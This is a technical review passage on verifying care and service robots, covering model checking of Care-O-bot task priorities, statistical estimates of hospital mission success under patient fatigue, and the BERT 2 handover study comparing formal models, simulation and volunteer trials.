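| If a fridge warning becomes possible while the robot is on its kitchen errand and not moving its tray, the robot drops the errand at the next step | holds |

The kitchen and television properties that failed correspond to two that had held in the Brahms model. Dixon and colleagues write that they could not prove any of the four earlier properties in the new model.

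The researchers changed the robot and the house together, so the comparison does not strictly show which change made the difference. They explain the earlier result by noting that only one task could become possible at a time in the original household. Adding priorities there would probably have changed nothing, because the robot's tasks compete only in a busier house. In that sense, whether the same robot passes or fails depends on the environment model.

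The NuSMV model has 130,593 reachable states, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds. The model is smaller than the 2014 Brahms model because the hand translation avoided Brahms's bookkeeping and left out delays of a minute or less. Yet it allows far more to happen in the house, so the number of states is a poor measure of how much of a resident's life a model covers.

### The doorbell and the fridge

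Dixon and colleagues ran NuSMV with counterexamples switched off, so their paper contains none. The robot's rules are enough to reconstruct a counterexample for the fridge warning. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, by Gainer, a Liverpool student, lists the rules in full.

1. The fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds, so the fridge warning (priority 60) is possible. Somebody rings the doorbell. The robot registers the ring (80) by setting an internal flag.
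2. While the flag is set, announcing the doorbell (70) takes precedence over the fridge warning (60). The robot says "Doorbell" and waits five seconds. Doing so does not clear the flag, so the robot announces the doorbell again.
3. When the flag has been set for more than ten seconds, another task (80) clears it. By then somebody has rung again, so the robot registers the new ring (80) and sets the flag once more.
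4. The run goes back to step 2 and repeats forever. The fridge warning is possible the whole time but is never the most urgent task.

With the real delays, somebody would have to ring roughly every 12 seconds without ever stopping. A designer could reasonably dismiss that run.

The rules also allow a more ordinary failure, which requires only one open door. If the person orders the robot to the sofa while the fridge door is open, the fridge warning (60) interrupts the sofa errand (40) after 30 seconds. The rules for the warning also cancel any outstanding order to go to the sofa, the table or the charger, so the person has to give the sofa order again. The earlier sofa property would fail on such a run unless some other task happened to take the robot to the sofa. The warning does not cancel an order to go to the kitchen, so the robot can start that errand again. Perhaps the designers wanted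 the warning to replace other errands, since the robot then lets the person choose whether to send it to the kitchen or have it wait. If so, the requirement "the robot does as it is told" needs an exception.

### Would a fairness assumption help?

A fairness assumption excludes runs in which something that should keep happening stops happening for good. It often has the form □◇p, meaning that however far the run has gone, p will be true again. Such assumptions can exclude unrealistic runs like the one with endless ringing, but p must be chosen carefully.

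The obvious assumption to add, □◇¬ringing ("the doorbell always goes quiet again"), does not rule out the counterexample, because the doorbell in it is quiet between rings. The tea robot had the same problem with people who always stepped aside but kept coming back.

Another candidate is that the robot eventually gets round to any task that keeps being possible:

□◇possible → □◇selected

This assumption excludes the counterexample, but it concerns the robot's own software, and it is false because under strict priorities a less urgent task can wait forever. That is the fault NuSMV found. To make the assumption true, the designers would have to change the software, for example by raising a task's priority the longer it waits.

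A more defensible assumption is about how busy the house is. Let *clear* be true whenever the robot is choosing its next task and nothing more urgent than the fridge warning is possible. Then □◇clear means that such moments keep occurring, which is plausible in a home. If the door is still open at one of them, the robot selects the warning. NuSMV verified that the robot gives the warning once it has selected it.

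Even so, the original property still fails, because the fridge sensor can change freely too. Somebody may open the fridge while the robot is announcing a visitor, take out the milk and close the door before the robot has finished. The robot gives no warning, and nobody needs one, but the formula requires a warning whenever the door is open. The formula therefore needs repair as well:

□◇clear → □((open ∧ ¬warned) → ◇(warned ∨ ¬open))

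In words, if the robot keeps getting clear moments, then whenever the door is open and the robot has not yet warned anyone, eventually either the robot warns someone or somebody closes the door. This should hold in the NuSMV model by the argument above, although Dixon and colleagues did not check it.

Neither version shows how soon the warning comes. A fairness assumption cannot guarantee a deadline, because it allows any finite delay, including an afternoon of ringing. To show that the robot gives the warning within ten minutes, the designer would need a numerical assumption, such as a maximum number of rings in that time. The model would also have to include the short delays that Dixon and colleagues removed.

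### When a result carries over to another model

There is a simple rule for when a result about one environment model also applies to another. If every run of model A is also a run of model B, then any property that holds on every run of B holds on every run of A:

if Runs(A) ⊆ Runs(B) and B ⊨ φ, then A ⊨ φ

This is the trace-inclusion principle. It works because a run of A that violated φ would also be a run of B, and B has no such run. Two runs count as the same here if they agree at every step on the facts that φ uses. The principle does not work in the other direction, so a property that holds in a quiet house may fail in a busy one. Claims that something is possible, such as "there is a run in which the person takes the medicine", instead carry over from the smaller model to the larger.

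Only some of the Care-O-bot models allow everything that the previous model allowed and more, though the rising state counts might suggest that they all do. If they all did, a single check of the largest model would cover the rest.

The model with 26 activities very probably contains the original one, because the researchers kept the original options that the log did not cover. If so, its results make the original ones redundant. The 26-activity model does not contain the replay, because the logged resident prepared food and a hot drink at the same time, and the modelled person must choose one activity at a time.

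The model with 133 combinations does not clearly contain any of the other models. It includes only the combinations that one resident produced in four and a half days. If this resident never ate in bed, no run includes a meal in bed. An activity that never occurred by itself in the log is not available as a separate option, although the model with 26 activities allows it. Timing may also differ. In the one combination whose rules Webster and colleagues print, the person can start it only before 5 p.m., while the person in the original model could act until 9 p.m. The results for the 133 combinations are therefore extra evidence about somebody who lives much as this resident did, and do not extend the earlier results to everybody.

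Dixon and colleagues' model comes closest to assuming nothing about the resident. Its sensors can take any values at any step, so whatever a resident does with the fridge, the sofa or the television, some run of the model contains the same readings. The three properties that held in the model should therefore also hold for residents who have never been in the Robot House, provided that the simplified timing does not matter and the robot's movements succeed. All three concern what the robot does after it has selected or started a task.

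A failure in such a permissive model needs more interpretation, since the counterexample may be a run that no real house would produce. The designer can then add an explicit assumption, such as □◇clear, and check again. Each assumption about the household becomes a formula that a carer or an engineer can question. In a model built from a log, the assumptions come from whatever the resident happened not to do, and they are much harder to notice. Dennis and colleagues fed their decision layer every combination of sensor facts for the same reason.

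### Translating the rules automatically

Translating 31 tasks by hand is slow and error-prone, and the Hertfordshire researchers kept changing the rules, so Gainer wrote CRutoN, a program that turns the robot's rules into NuSMV input. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later presented it in *CRutoN* (2017), a paper at a conference on formal methods.

The rules are short English phrases such as "Turn light on Care-O-Bot 3.2 to yellow". The user of CRutoN supplies a small grammar that defines each phrase pattern, including which words name a variable and which give its value. The program uses this grammar to build an intermediate description of every task, with its conditions, actions, priority and interruptibility, and then generates the NuSMV code. It can match misspelt names, which helps when a database contains typing errors. For the default rules, the user had to intervene only once, for a task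 that had no conditions. When Hertfordshire supplied another set of rules with new patterns, Gainer could describe all of them by extending the grammar.

The generated model gave the same seven results as the handwritten one. This is a useful check on both translations, but it isn't independent because Gainer had studied the handwritten model closely. The robot's rules also had no official semantics, so Gainer used the rules and correspondence with Hertfordshire to work out how the robot selects its tasks. Both models could therefore contain the same misunderstanding. CRutoN also treats each action as happening completely or not at all, so in the model a robot that starts driving to the kitchen always arrives.

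Users can choose how many seconds one step of the model represents. In Gainer's example, a step lasts ten minutes, and the condition that the fridge has been open for 30 seconds becomes true after a single step. Coarser timing keeps the model small. The generated model was about an eighth of the size of the handwritten one with the default settings, which dropped the shorter time conditions, and about twice its size when Gainer kept those conditions. In both cases it had more reachable states than the handwritten one.

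None of the seven properties concerns medicine. A suitable one could have shown that, under Gainer's list of rules, the robot would never give the 5 p.m. medicine reminder. The list marks the reminder as a task that the robot may not select by itself, and no other task starts it. The researchers may have switched it off for an experiment. The internal flag for "medicine due" is already true before 5 p.m., so a formula that requires only this flag would still hold, while one requiring the robot to say "It's time for your medicine" would fail. If Webster and colleagues' medicine property refers to the same flag, it could not have revealed the problem.

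Automatic translation is especially useful when residents add their own tasks. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) is a proof-of-concept study of interference between new and existing tasks in robots that learn new behaviours from technical and non-technical users. For example, a new task with a priority above 50 could interrupt the medicine reminder even though nobody had edited the reminder's rules.

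## Predicting whether a hospital task succeeds with tired or unpredictable people

The Care-O-bot checks gave yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities in the modelled person's choices had no effect on them. Hospitals often need to know how likely a delay is. A patient who stops to catch their breath, for example, breaks no rule but may make the robot late for its next job. Between 2020 and 2023, Livia Lestingi, Marcello Bersani, Matteo Rossi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano developed tools for estimating such risks. A designer describes the building, the robot, the people and the tasks. The tools turn this description into a formal model and simulate it many times to estimate the probability that the robot finishes within a time limit.

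Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) describe the fullest version in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*. They collected 41 service-robot scenarios, judged 27 to be in scope and could express 24 of those. Medicine reminders were out of scope because the tools are for people and robots who have to coordinate their movements. *Formal Verification for Human-Robot Interaction in Medical Environments* (Choi, Park and Park, 2021), a five-page conference paper, also addresses hospital settings and cites the first Care-O-bot study.

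*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) describes the Milan group's earliest model, in which a robot leads a patient down an endless corridor, stopping and starting at random without checking on the patient. The patient's chance of collapsing from exhaustion was negligible for the first five minutes but passed 90% after two hours. Later versions added a controller that monitors the patient's fatigue.

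### A patient who gets tired

The group models each person as a stochastic hybrid automaton, which is a hybrid automaton with probabilities added. Its main parts are:

- a finite set of modes, called locations, one of which is the starting location;
- variables with real-number values, including clocks;
- a flow condition for each location, which is a differential equation for how the variables change there;
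- invariants, which are conditions that must hold for the automaton to stay in a location;
- edges between locations, each with a condition for taking it and updates to the variables;
- channels, which let an edge in one automaton trigger an edge in another;
- probability distributions for random parameters, for waiting times and for the choice between edges.

A patient who follows the robot has three main locations: standing, walking and collapsed. Fatigue F runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). If it is F₀ when the patient starts walking or standing, then t seconds later it is

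F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt) while walking

F(t) = F₀e^(−ρt) while standing

The fatigue rate λ determines how fast the patient tires, and the recovery rate ρ determines how fast they recover. Each time the patient starts to walk or stand, the automaton draws a new rate from a normal distribution. The mean and spread depend on which of five profiles the designer chose: young and healthy, young and sick, elderly and healthy, elderly and sick, or severe respiratory disease. Two patients with the same profile can therefore tire at different speeds, and one patient can tire faster on one walk than on another.

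The patient also makes choices. When the controller tells them to walk or to stop, they obey with a fixed probability and otherwise carry on as they were. They may also start or stop without being told. At every sensor reading, the automaton draws a random number between 0 and a maximum M, and the patient starts or stops if the number reaches a threshold T. The probability of this at each reading is

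p = 1 − T/M

The designer can set this unpredictability to low, normal or high, or switch it off for a preliminary test. Modelled patients can stop anywhere on the route but cannot leave it.

Other roles have their own automata. A doctor who leads the robot decides when to set off, and the robot follows. A doctor waiting for a delivery can wander, and the robot adjusts its destination.

### The battery and the controller

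The battery is either discharging, recharging or flat. Its voltage follows a cubic curve that the researchers fitted to readings from a real robot.

The controller regularly checks the people's positions and fatigue and the robot's charge. It has full command of the robot but can only advise the people. When the robot leads someone, the controller stops them both if the person is too tired or too far behind, or if the robot's battery is low. If the battery is low, the controller also sends the robot to its charger.

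A mission succeeds when the robot has served everybody on the list. It fails if somebody reaches a fatigue of 1 or the battery runs flat. Running out of time counts as neither, so the probabilities of success and failure need not add up to 1.

The robot in the model has no mechanical faults. It also has no gripper, so the model does not include errors in handling a kit. The model represents people and robots as single points and leaves collision avoidance to the robot's own software.

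### From a description to a probability

One of the group's examples is set in a T-shaped corridor, where a robot with 40% charge has to lead a patient to the waiting room and then bring a medical kit to a doctor. The designer enters the corridor's dimensions and the positions of the waiting room and the kit. The patient is young and sick, walks at 80 centimetres a second and has low unpredictability. The doctor is elderly and healthy, with normal unpredictability.

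The mission itself takes two short instructions. `do robot_leader for HUM1 with target WR` tells the robot to lead the patient to the waiting room. `do robot_transporter for HUM2 with target KIT2` then tells it to fetch the kit for the doctor. The designer also asks for the probability of success within 120 seconds, which is the property

◇≤120 success

or in words, the mission succeeds at some point in the first 120 seconds. The patient has 44.5 metres to walk, which takes about 56 seconds without a stop.

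The tools generate the automata and pass them to Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, which simulates the mission many times. Each run either meets the deadline or misses it. In one run, the patient might stop halfway and make the robot wait, and the doctor might wander off while the robot is fetching the kit; in another, neither may happen.

Uppaal uses the number of successful runs to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of plausible values for the true probability of success. If k of n runs succeed, the lower end of a 95% interval is the probability of success at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance. If somebody repeated the experiment many times with the same n, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

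In these studies, Uppaal stops when the interval extends no more than 0.05 either side of its midpoint. This usually takes the most runs when the probability is near a half. The largest number in the 2023 comparison with a physical robot was 395, whereas the standard bound from the introduction would require 738 for the same precision, whatever the probability. If every run succeeds, 29 are enough. The upper end of the interval is then 1, so Uppaal assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the lower end, giving a lower limit of 0.05^(1/29), or about 0.902. A result of "0.950 ± 0.05" after 29 runs therefore means that all 29 succeeded, and 0.95 is the middle of the interval.

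The interval covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of simulations. If the modelled patient stops half as often as real patients do, running more simulations will narrow the interval but won't correct the resulting error.

Lestingi and colleagues do not report a probability for this mission. In the closest mission with published results, the doctor also leads the robot to an examination room after receiving the kit, and the robot then goes back for the patient. Uppaal estimated a success probability of 0.909 ± 0.05 within 520 seconds. The estimate fell to 0.597 with a limit of 450 seconds and to 0.227 with a limit of 400 seconds. A designer who looked only at the first figure might not notice how much the deadline matters.

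The designer can change the mission and run the analysis again. When the robot served the doctor first and then took the patient straight to the examination room, Uppaal estimated a 0.950 ± 0.05 probability of success within 350 seconds. The patient's expected peak fatigue fell from 0.25 to 0.14. Because the patient walks once instead of twice, fatigue would probably still fall even if the rates in the model are somewhat wrong.

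### Comparing the predictions with deployments

The group tested the predictions in two studies with different mixes of real and virtual participants. No patients or on-duty doctors took part in either study.

| Study | Robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | simulated | avatars that real people controlled |
| 2023 | a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot | avatars that software controlled, with the designer able to step in from the keyboard |

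In the earlier study, *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) translated the automata into program code and ran each of three configurations about 100 times. The robot led one person to an item and then followed a doctor to some tools. Uppaal predicted a success probability between 0.902 and 1 for every configuration, and the observed rates were 96.1%, 94.5% and 100%. The paper gives 389 runs for each prediction, but 389 successes would have put the lower end of the interval above 0.99. The reported interval matches 29 successes in 29 runs.

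The researchers then deliberately caused two failures that the predictions had missed. In one, the doctor set off about 270 seconds late and the robot, which had started with 30% charge, ran out of power. Starting the robot with more charge is a simple fix. In the other, a person with a poor fatigue profile wandered off the route and kept walking for about 450 seconds, until they were exhausted. A designer cannot fix that by changing a setting, because the model doesn't allow people to leave the route.

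In the 2023 study, the TurtleBot3 drove around a floor of a university building while its human partners were simulated. The researchers ran three missions a total of 337 times, which took about 64 hours. In one mission the robot led a person from an office to a cupboard, and in another the person led the robot. In the third, the robot started with almost no charge. They also calculated Clopper-Pearson intervals for the observed successes.

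| Mission | Time limit | Predicted success | Simulated runs | Observed success | Deployed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 75 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 110 |
| Robot leads | 50 s | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 250 | 0.800 ± 0.07 | 110 |
| Robot leads | 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 395 | 0.500 ± 0.10 | 110 |
| Robot leads | 34 s | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 296 | 0.252 ± 0.08 | 110 |
| Person leads | 50 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 120 |
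| Person leads | 35 s | 0.409 ± 0.05 | 389 | 0.395 ± 0.09 | 120 |
| Battery nearly flat | 150 s | 0.000 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.000 ± 0.05 | 107 |

The largest gap is at 40 seconds, where the model predicted 0.433 and the researchers observed 0.500. The two intervals overlap. Even if 0.433 were exactly right, about one in six batches of 110 runs would differ from it by at least this much. The researchers scored the same 110 or 120 runs against each time limit, so the rows for one mission are not independent confirmations.

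The results for the robot itself are convincing. The researchers fitted the battery curve to three full discharge and recharge cycles, and it differed from a fourth by at most 0.54%. In the mission with the nearly flat battery, the charger was about three and a half minutes away and the robot had two and a half minutes of power left. The model predicted that the mission would fail, and it failed in all 107 runs.

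The results for the people are much weaker evidence. The scripts that moved the avatars came from the same automata used for the predictions, so the avatars were likely to behave as predicted. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan experiments with real people. The missions also barely tested the fatigue rules. Average peak fatigue was about 2% when the robot led and at most 20% when the person led, well below the 60% at which the controller intervened in the group's later missions.

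Those later missions, with doctors and patients, had only five deployed runs each. Three successes in five are compatible with any success probability from about 15% to 95%, so these runs provide very little confirmation. For the mission with the kit and the examination room, the paper reports an observed success rate of 50% within 450 seconds, which is impossible with five runs.

### Where the numbers about people come from

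*Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) points out that a formal model needs explicit assumptions about the human. The Milan group's equations make these assumptions explicit, but the values in the equations have less support.

The fatigue curves come from ergonomics research and describe how a muscle tires and recovers. The group also cites experiments in which a normal distribution fitted the variation between people. For the virtual people in the 2023 deployments, it used published recordings of electrical activity in the leg muscles of people on a treadmill. These sources are reasonable for physical strain, but it is less clear whether they also describe a patient who is breathless or in pain. The model treats standing as rest, which may be wrong for somebody who needs a chair.

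The rates also changed between papers. *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) set λ to 0.005 per second for a young, healthy person, who could then walk for about 23 minutes. The 2021 study put the same profile's endurance at 9,210 seconds, or more than two and a half hours, which implies a rate ten times lower. If the controller stopped people at a fatigue of 0.7, a limit the 2021 paper uses as an example, a healthy young person could walk continuously for four minutes at the higher rate and 40 minutes at the lower one.

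The 2020 healthcare paper also compared three patients on the same route.

| Patient | Walking speed | λ | Recovery rate | Time limit | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 18 cm/s | 0.005 | 0.005 | 300 s | 0.717 to 0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 8 cm/s | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 300 s | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 cm/s | 0.025 | 0.001 | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

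Speed and both rates vary together here, so the table does not show how much each one matters, though the equations make it fairly clear for the last patient. That patient's destination is at least 11 metres away, which takes nearly four minutes at 5 centimetres a second. The patient reaches the controller's fatigue limit of 0.9 after about 92 seconds and has to rest until fatigue falls to 0.3. That takes ln(3)/0.001, or about 1,099 seconds, longer than the whole time limit. With the elderly patient's recovery rate, the same rest would take 314 seconds and the patient could probably arrive in time. The prediction that the mission is practically impossible therefore depends heavily on one recovery rate and on the controller's two fatigue limits.

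The numbers for choices have the weakest basis. The papers refer to theoretical work on free will and randomness, but they give no data on how often patients ignore an instruction or stop unprompted. Small changes in these numbers could matter. The 2021 study read its sensors once a second, so a patient with a 1% chance of stopping at each reading would have a 43% chance of stopping at least once during the 56-second walk to the waiting room. With a 2% chance at each reading, that rises to 68%. The model also treats stops as unrelated to anything else, so an exhausted patient is no more likely to stop than a rested one.

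Lestingi and colleagues considered treating the person as an opponent in a game, which covers every possible action without needing probabilities. They preferred probabilities because a game gives unlikely behaviour the same weight as likely behaviour. This is a fair objection for a planner who wants a typical completion time, but unlikely behaviour may matter most for a safety requirement.

### Adding mistakes and learning from logs

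The main 2023 model leaves out some human errors, such as dropping an item during a handover. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) added errors to the framework in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*. They modelled error phenotypes, the observable forms that errors take, and let the designer set how likely each one is. In scenarios based on healthcare, they found that different settings changed the estimated outcome and could guide the choice of mission.

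Adjusting the likelihood of a mistake is useful even when nobody knows the right value. A designer can raise it until the mission no longer meets its target, then ask nurses whether people make the mistake that often.

The group has also worked on replacing assumptions about human behaviour with recorded data. In a doctoral thesis, Lestingi (2023) introduced an algorithm, L\*SHA, that learns a stochastic hybrid automaton of human behaviour from data collected during deployment. The designer then puts the learned automaton into the model and repeats the verification. If the data come from avatars, the automaton will describe the avatars' behaviour, so a hospital would need recordings of its own patients and staff.

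## Testing a handover by model checking, simulation and physical trials

Software controlled the people's movements in the Milan group's 2023 deployments, so nobody could depart from the model by pulling too gently or letting go. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) tested a robot using a formal model, a simulator and trials with ten volunteers, as reported in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. At first the three methods gave different success rates for the same task, and the researchers looked for the cause of each difference.

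The task comes from manufacturing, where a robot hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling together. Care robots also hand things to people, and the requirements draw partly on the international standard for personal care robots.

### When the robot lets go

The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. When the person gives a signal, BERT 2 picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers that they are ready too, then looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. (In the trials, an operator passed on the spoken signals by pressing a key.) The robot now checks three conditions:

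- **Gaze.** Motion-tracking cameras measure the position and angle of the person's head, which shows roughly whether they are looking at the leg.
- **Pressure.** A shift in the robot's finger positions suggests that the person is taking the weight.
- **Location.** The cameras show whether the person's hand is on the leg.

BERT 2 opens its hand only if all three conditions hold within a time limit. Each check can give a false negative, in which the sensor misses that the person is ready and the robot keeps the leg. It can also give a false positive, in which the sensor reports that the person is ready when they aren't, and the robot may drop the leg. If the object were a hot drink, a false positive would be much worse than a false negative.

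The main requirement was that the handover succeed at least 95% of the time in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues compared the methods on this requirement because differences between the success rates can reveal modelling mistakes that a yes-or-no result would not show.

### Realism and coverage

Simulation-based testing falls between model checking and physical trials in realism. The robot's real control code runs in a simulated physical world while monitors check whether the robot meets its requirements. The simulation captures more of the physics than a formal model does. However, each simulated handover took about 69 seconds, so the researchers could test only a sample of the possible handovers. Physical trials are the most realistic and the most expensive, and some situations are too dangerous to test with people.

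In *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, which announced the project behind this work, Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues argued for combining methods because each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses, and said that simulation cannot replace real human interaction. Webster and colleagues call their version of this idea corroborative verification and validation. When two methods disagree, they look for a mistake in a model, a requirement or a tool, correct it and compare again.

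All the success rates below are for a "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed.

| Step | Evidence | Success rate | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First formal model | 100.0% | the robot satisfies the factory requirement (wrongly, as it turned out) |
| 2 | 100 simulations | 80% | the robot can drop the leg |
| 3 | 100 trials with volunteers | 88% | drops are rarer than in simulation, but sensors miss people who are ready |
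| 4 | 500 simulations after tuning | 87.8% | the control software can crash |
| 5 | Revised formal model | 88.0% | the first model had let the robot repeat its sensor readings |

### Tracing the disagreements

The researchers wrote the formal model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In the model, the person always looked, pulled and held correctly. The researchers had no measurements of sensor accuracy, so they guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. PRISM computed a success probability of 0.999995.

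The result was so high because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. All three sensors are correct at the same time with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. If the robot took six independent sets of readings, the chance that every set contained an error would be below one in 100,000.

In the first simulations, the leg sometimes fell while the robot was grasping or carrying it. Nobody had considered this, and the formal model had no step in which it could happen. The simulator's original monitor would also have missed these falls, because it started only after all three sensor checks had succeeded. The researchers rewrote the monitor to start when the robot grasps the leg.

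Before inviting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the fault found in simulation was real, but the simulated robot had lost its grip far more often, in about 20% of runs.

Ten adults then attempted ten handovers each. Eight had experience in robotics: four postdoctoral researchers, three postgraduate students and an entrepreneur. All ten said they had no physical disability that would affect the task. They practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, which took 4.8 attempts on average, and were told to try to succeed every time.

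Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, missed the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of their hand three times. All seven missed pulls were gentler than the others, which matters for care because a frail person may pull gently every time. The robot misjudged the hand's position when the cameras briefly lost track of the leg and located it in the wrong place.

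Webster and colleagues used these results to tune the simulator. They gave the robot and the leg more realistic physical properties and made the simulated cameras misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings. To approximate the observed failure rate, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers succeeded. In one run the control code crashed because it could not connect to the software that plans the arm's movements and had no instructions for handling that failure.

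When the researchers replaced the 95% guesses in their formal model with the measured error rates, the success probability stayed at almost 100%. This was because the measured rates were per handover, while the model applied them to every reading and let the robot try again. Allowing only one reading per sensor lowered the probability to 90.0%. Adding dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%, and adding the crash reduced it to 88.0%.

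The distinction between readings and handovers also matters to a designer deciding whether to take several readings during each handover. Repeated readings help if the errors are independent, but someone who pulls too gently at one moment will probably do so again at the next.

### What the agreement is worth

The final result from PRISM can be worked out by hand:

0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

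The first two factors are the proportions of handovers in which the robot detected the pull (91 of 98) and the hand (95 of 98). The third is the proportion in which it kept its grip (98 of 100), and the last is the proportion of simulations without a crash (499 of 500). The first three factors come from the same trials that the model then matches, and the researchers had also tuned the simulator to those trials, so the agreement is largely a result of fitting. A stronger test would have been to predict the results of new trials, perhaps with different volunteers or a heavier object.

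Webster and colleagues summarise the three final rates as 87.9% "± 0.1%". This range shows how close the rates are to each other but indicates little about how close they are to the true rate. An exact 95% interval for 88 successes in 100 trials runs from about 80% to 94%. Even that may be too narrow, because it treats the trials as independent, yet four volunteers had no failures and one, a postdoctoral roboticist, had four. The researchers found no significant effect of experience or practice, but with ten people they could have detected only a large effect.

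The trials are still enough to show whether the robot meets the main requirement. The whole interval lies above 60% and below 95%, so the robot is good enough for the laboratory but not for the factory. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate.

The other methods were more useful for finding faults. If the crash happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it will not occur in 100 trials. The crash may never happen on the real robot, since the simulator puts a different load on the computer, but the researchers kept it in the model as a precaution.

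A fitted model can also help compare repairs. By the same multiplication, a robot that never missed a pull would succeed in 94.8% of handovers, just short of the factory requirement. Eliminating only the location errors would give 90.8%, and eliminating only the dropped legs 89.8%. To meet the requirement, the designers would have to reduce at least two of the three kinds of failure.

### The other seven requirements

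The researchers checked seven other requirements but did not resolve the disagreements. The entries for trials and simulations give passes out of the number of runs that tested the requirement.

| Requirement | Trials | Simulations | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. If the person is not ready, the robot does not hand over the object | never tested | 53 of 53 | probability 1 |
| 3. If the person is ready, the robot hands it over | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.880 |
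| 4. The robot reaches a decision within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | no figure given |
| 5. The robot always times out, releases the object or decides not to | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| 6. The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | not modelled |
| 7. The robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves at less than 250 mm/s | 90 of 90 | never tested | not modelled |

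Requirement 2 is the one that should stop the robot from dropping something, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the table suggests. Every volunteer was ready in every physical trial, so those trials never tested it. In the simulator, the monitor counted a person as "not ready" whenever the sensors reported this. It counted 53 such cases, which equals the total of 32 missed pulls and 21 location errors in the same 500 runs, so these were very probably people who were ready but whom the sensors had misread.

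PRISM's result has a similar weakness. The modelled person always gets gaze, pressure and location right, and the final model sets the false-positive rate to zero because the trials produced no false positives, which they could not have done when the participants were always ready. None of the three methods tested what happens when a sensor wrongly reports that somebody is holding the object.

The different meanings of "ready" also explain the results for requirement 3. In the trials, the researchers judged from observation and video whether the person was ready, so a missed pull counted as a failure. In the simulations, "ready" meant that the sensors all indicated readiness, so a missed pull could not count as a failure.

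The robot broke requirement 7 in 20 of the 98 trials that tested it, by moving too fast as it returned to its starting pose. The paper's text gives the number of violations as 78, but its table lists 78 passes, and the text calls the violations occasional. The same fault appeared in 63 of 500 simulation runs. Webster and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's speed during this return to avoid dangerous collisions.

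For requirement 8, the trials covered a case that the simulations missed. The simulated person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other, but real people often came that close to the robot. However, the robot's own sensors measured the speed and distance, and the researchers advise using independent instruments in practice.

### Generating tests automatically

In all 500 tuned simulations, the person followed the same sequence of high-level actions, while details such as the force of the pull varied. A wider test needs scripts in which people change their minds or ask for the wrong thing, and writing hundreds of these by hand is slow. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared three ways of generating them automatically.

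One example is a home-care robot, TIAGo, in a simulated flat. It brings food to a person with limited mobility, clears the table, and checks the fridge door and the sink taps. A small dog also lives in the flat. TIAGo stops if its laser detects anything within 20 centimetres, and it returns to its charger after each job.

Each test controls what the person and the dog do, and the robot's real code responds. The generator first produces an outline, such as "ask for food, then ask for the table to be cleared", then fills in the exact values. The three methods differ in how they produce the outline.

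The simplest method chooses requests at random. The second uses a model checker. The researchers model the person, dog, sensor and robot, then use the tool to check whether some event is possible, such as the robot reaching a particular place within a minute. If it is, the tool returns a run in which it happens. The researchers remove the robot's steps from this run, leaving a script for the person and the dog.

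The third method models the person, dog, sensor and robot as agents with beliefs, goals and plans. An extra agent gives them different beliefs, for example that the person wants food, and the program records which plans they carry out. Araiza-Illan and colleagues found that these models took about three hours to write, compared with five and a half for those used by the model checker.

They ran 50 tests with each method, each lasting at most 700 seconds. The table shows how many tests violated each requirement.

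| Requirement | Random | Model checker | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food taken from the fridge eventually reaches the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| An idle robot goes to its charger or stays there | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| The robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| The robot does not stand still for long away from its charger | 36 | 46 | 38 |

When TIAGo and the dog collided, the robot fell over and could not get up, so it failed that job and any later ones. Stopping for an obstacle may not help if the obstacle runs into the robot. The speed violations happened because nothing in the code for the robot's base enforced the limit.

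Random testing was enough to find violations of all four requirements here, though the agents' tests reached slightly more of the code, 86% in total. The choice of method mattered more in the researchers' other example, an earlier version of the BERT 2 table assembly in which the person can ask for up to four legs. None of the 160 random tests reached a case where the person asked for four legs and the robot found them ready for at least one. Most of the random tests timed out because random requests seldom come in the order that the robot expects. The model checker and the agents each produced 24 tests that reached this case.

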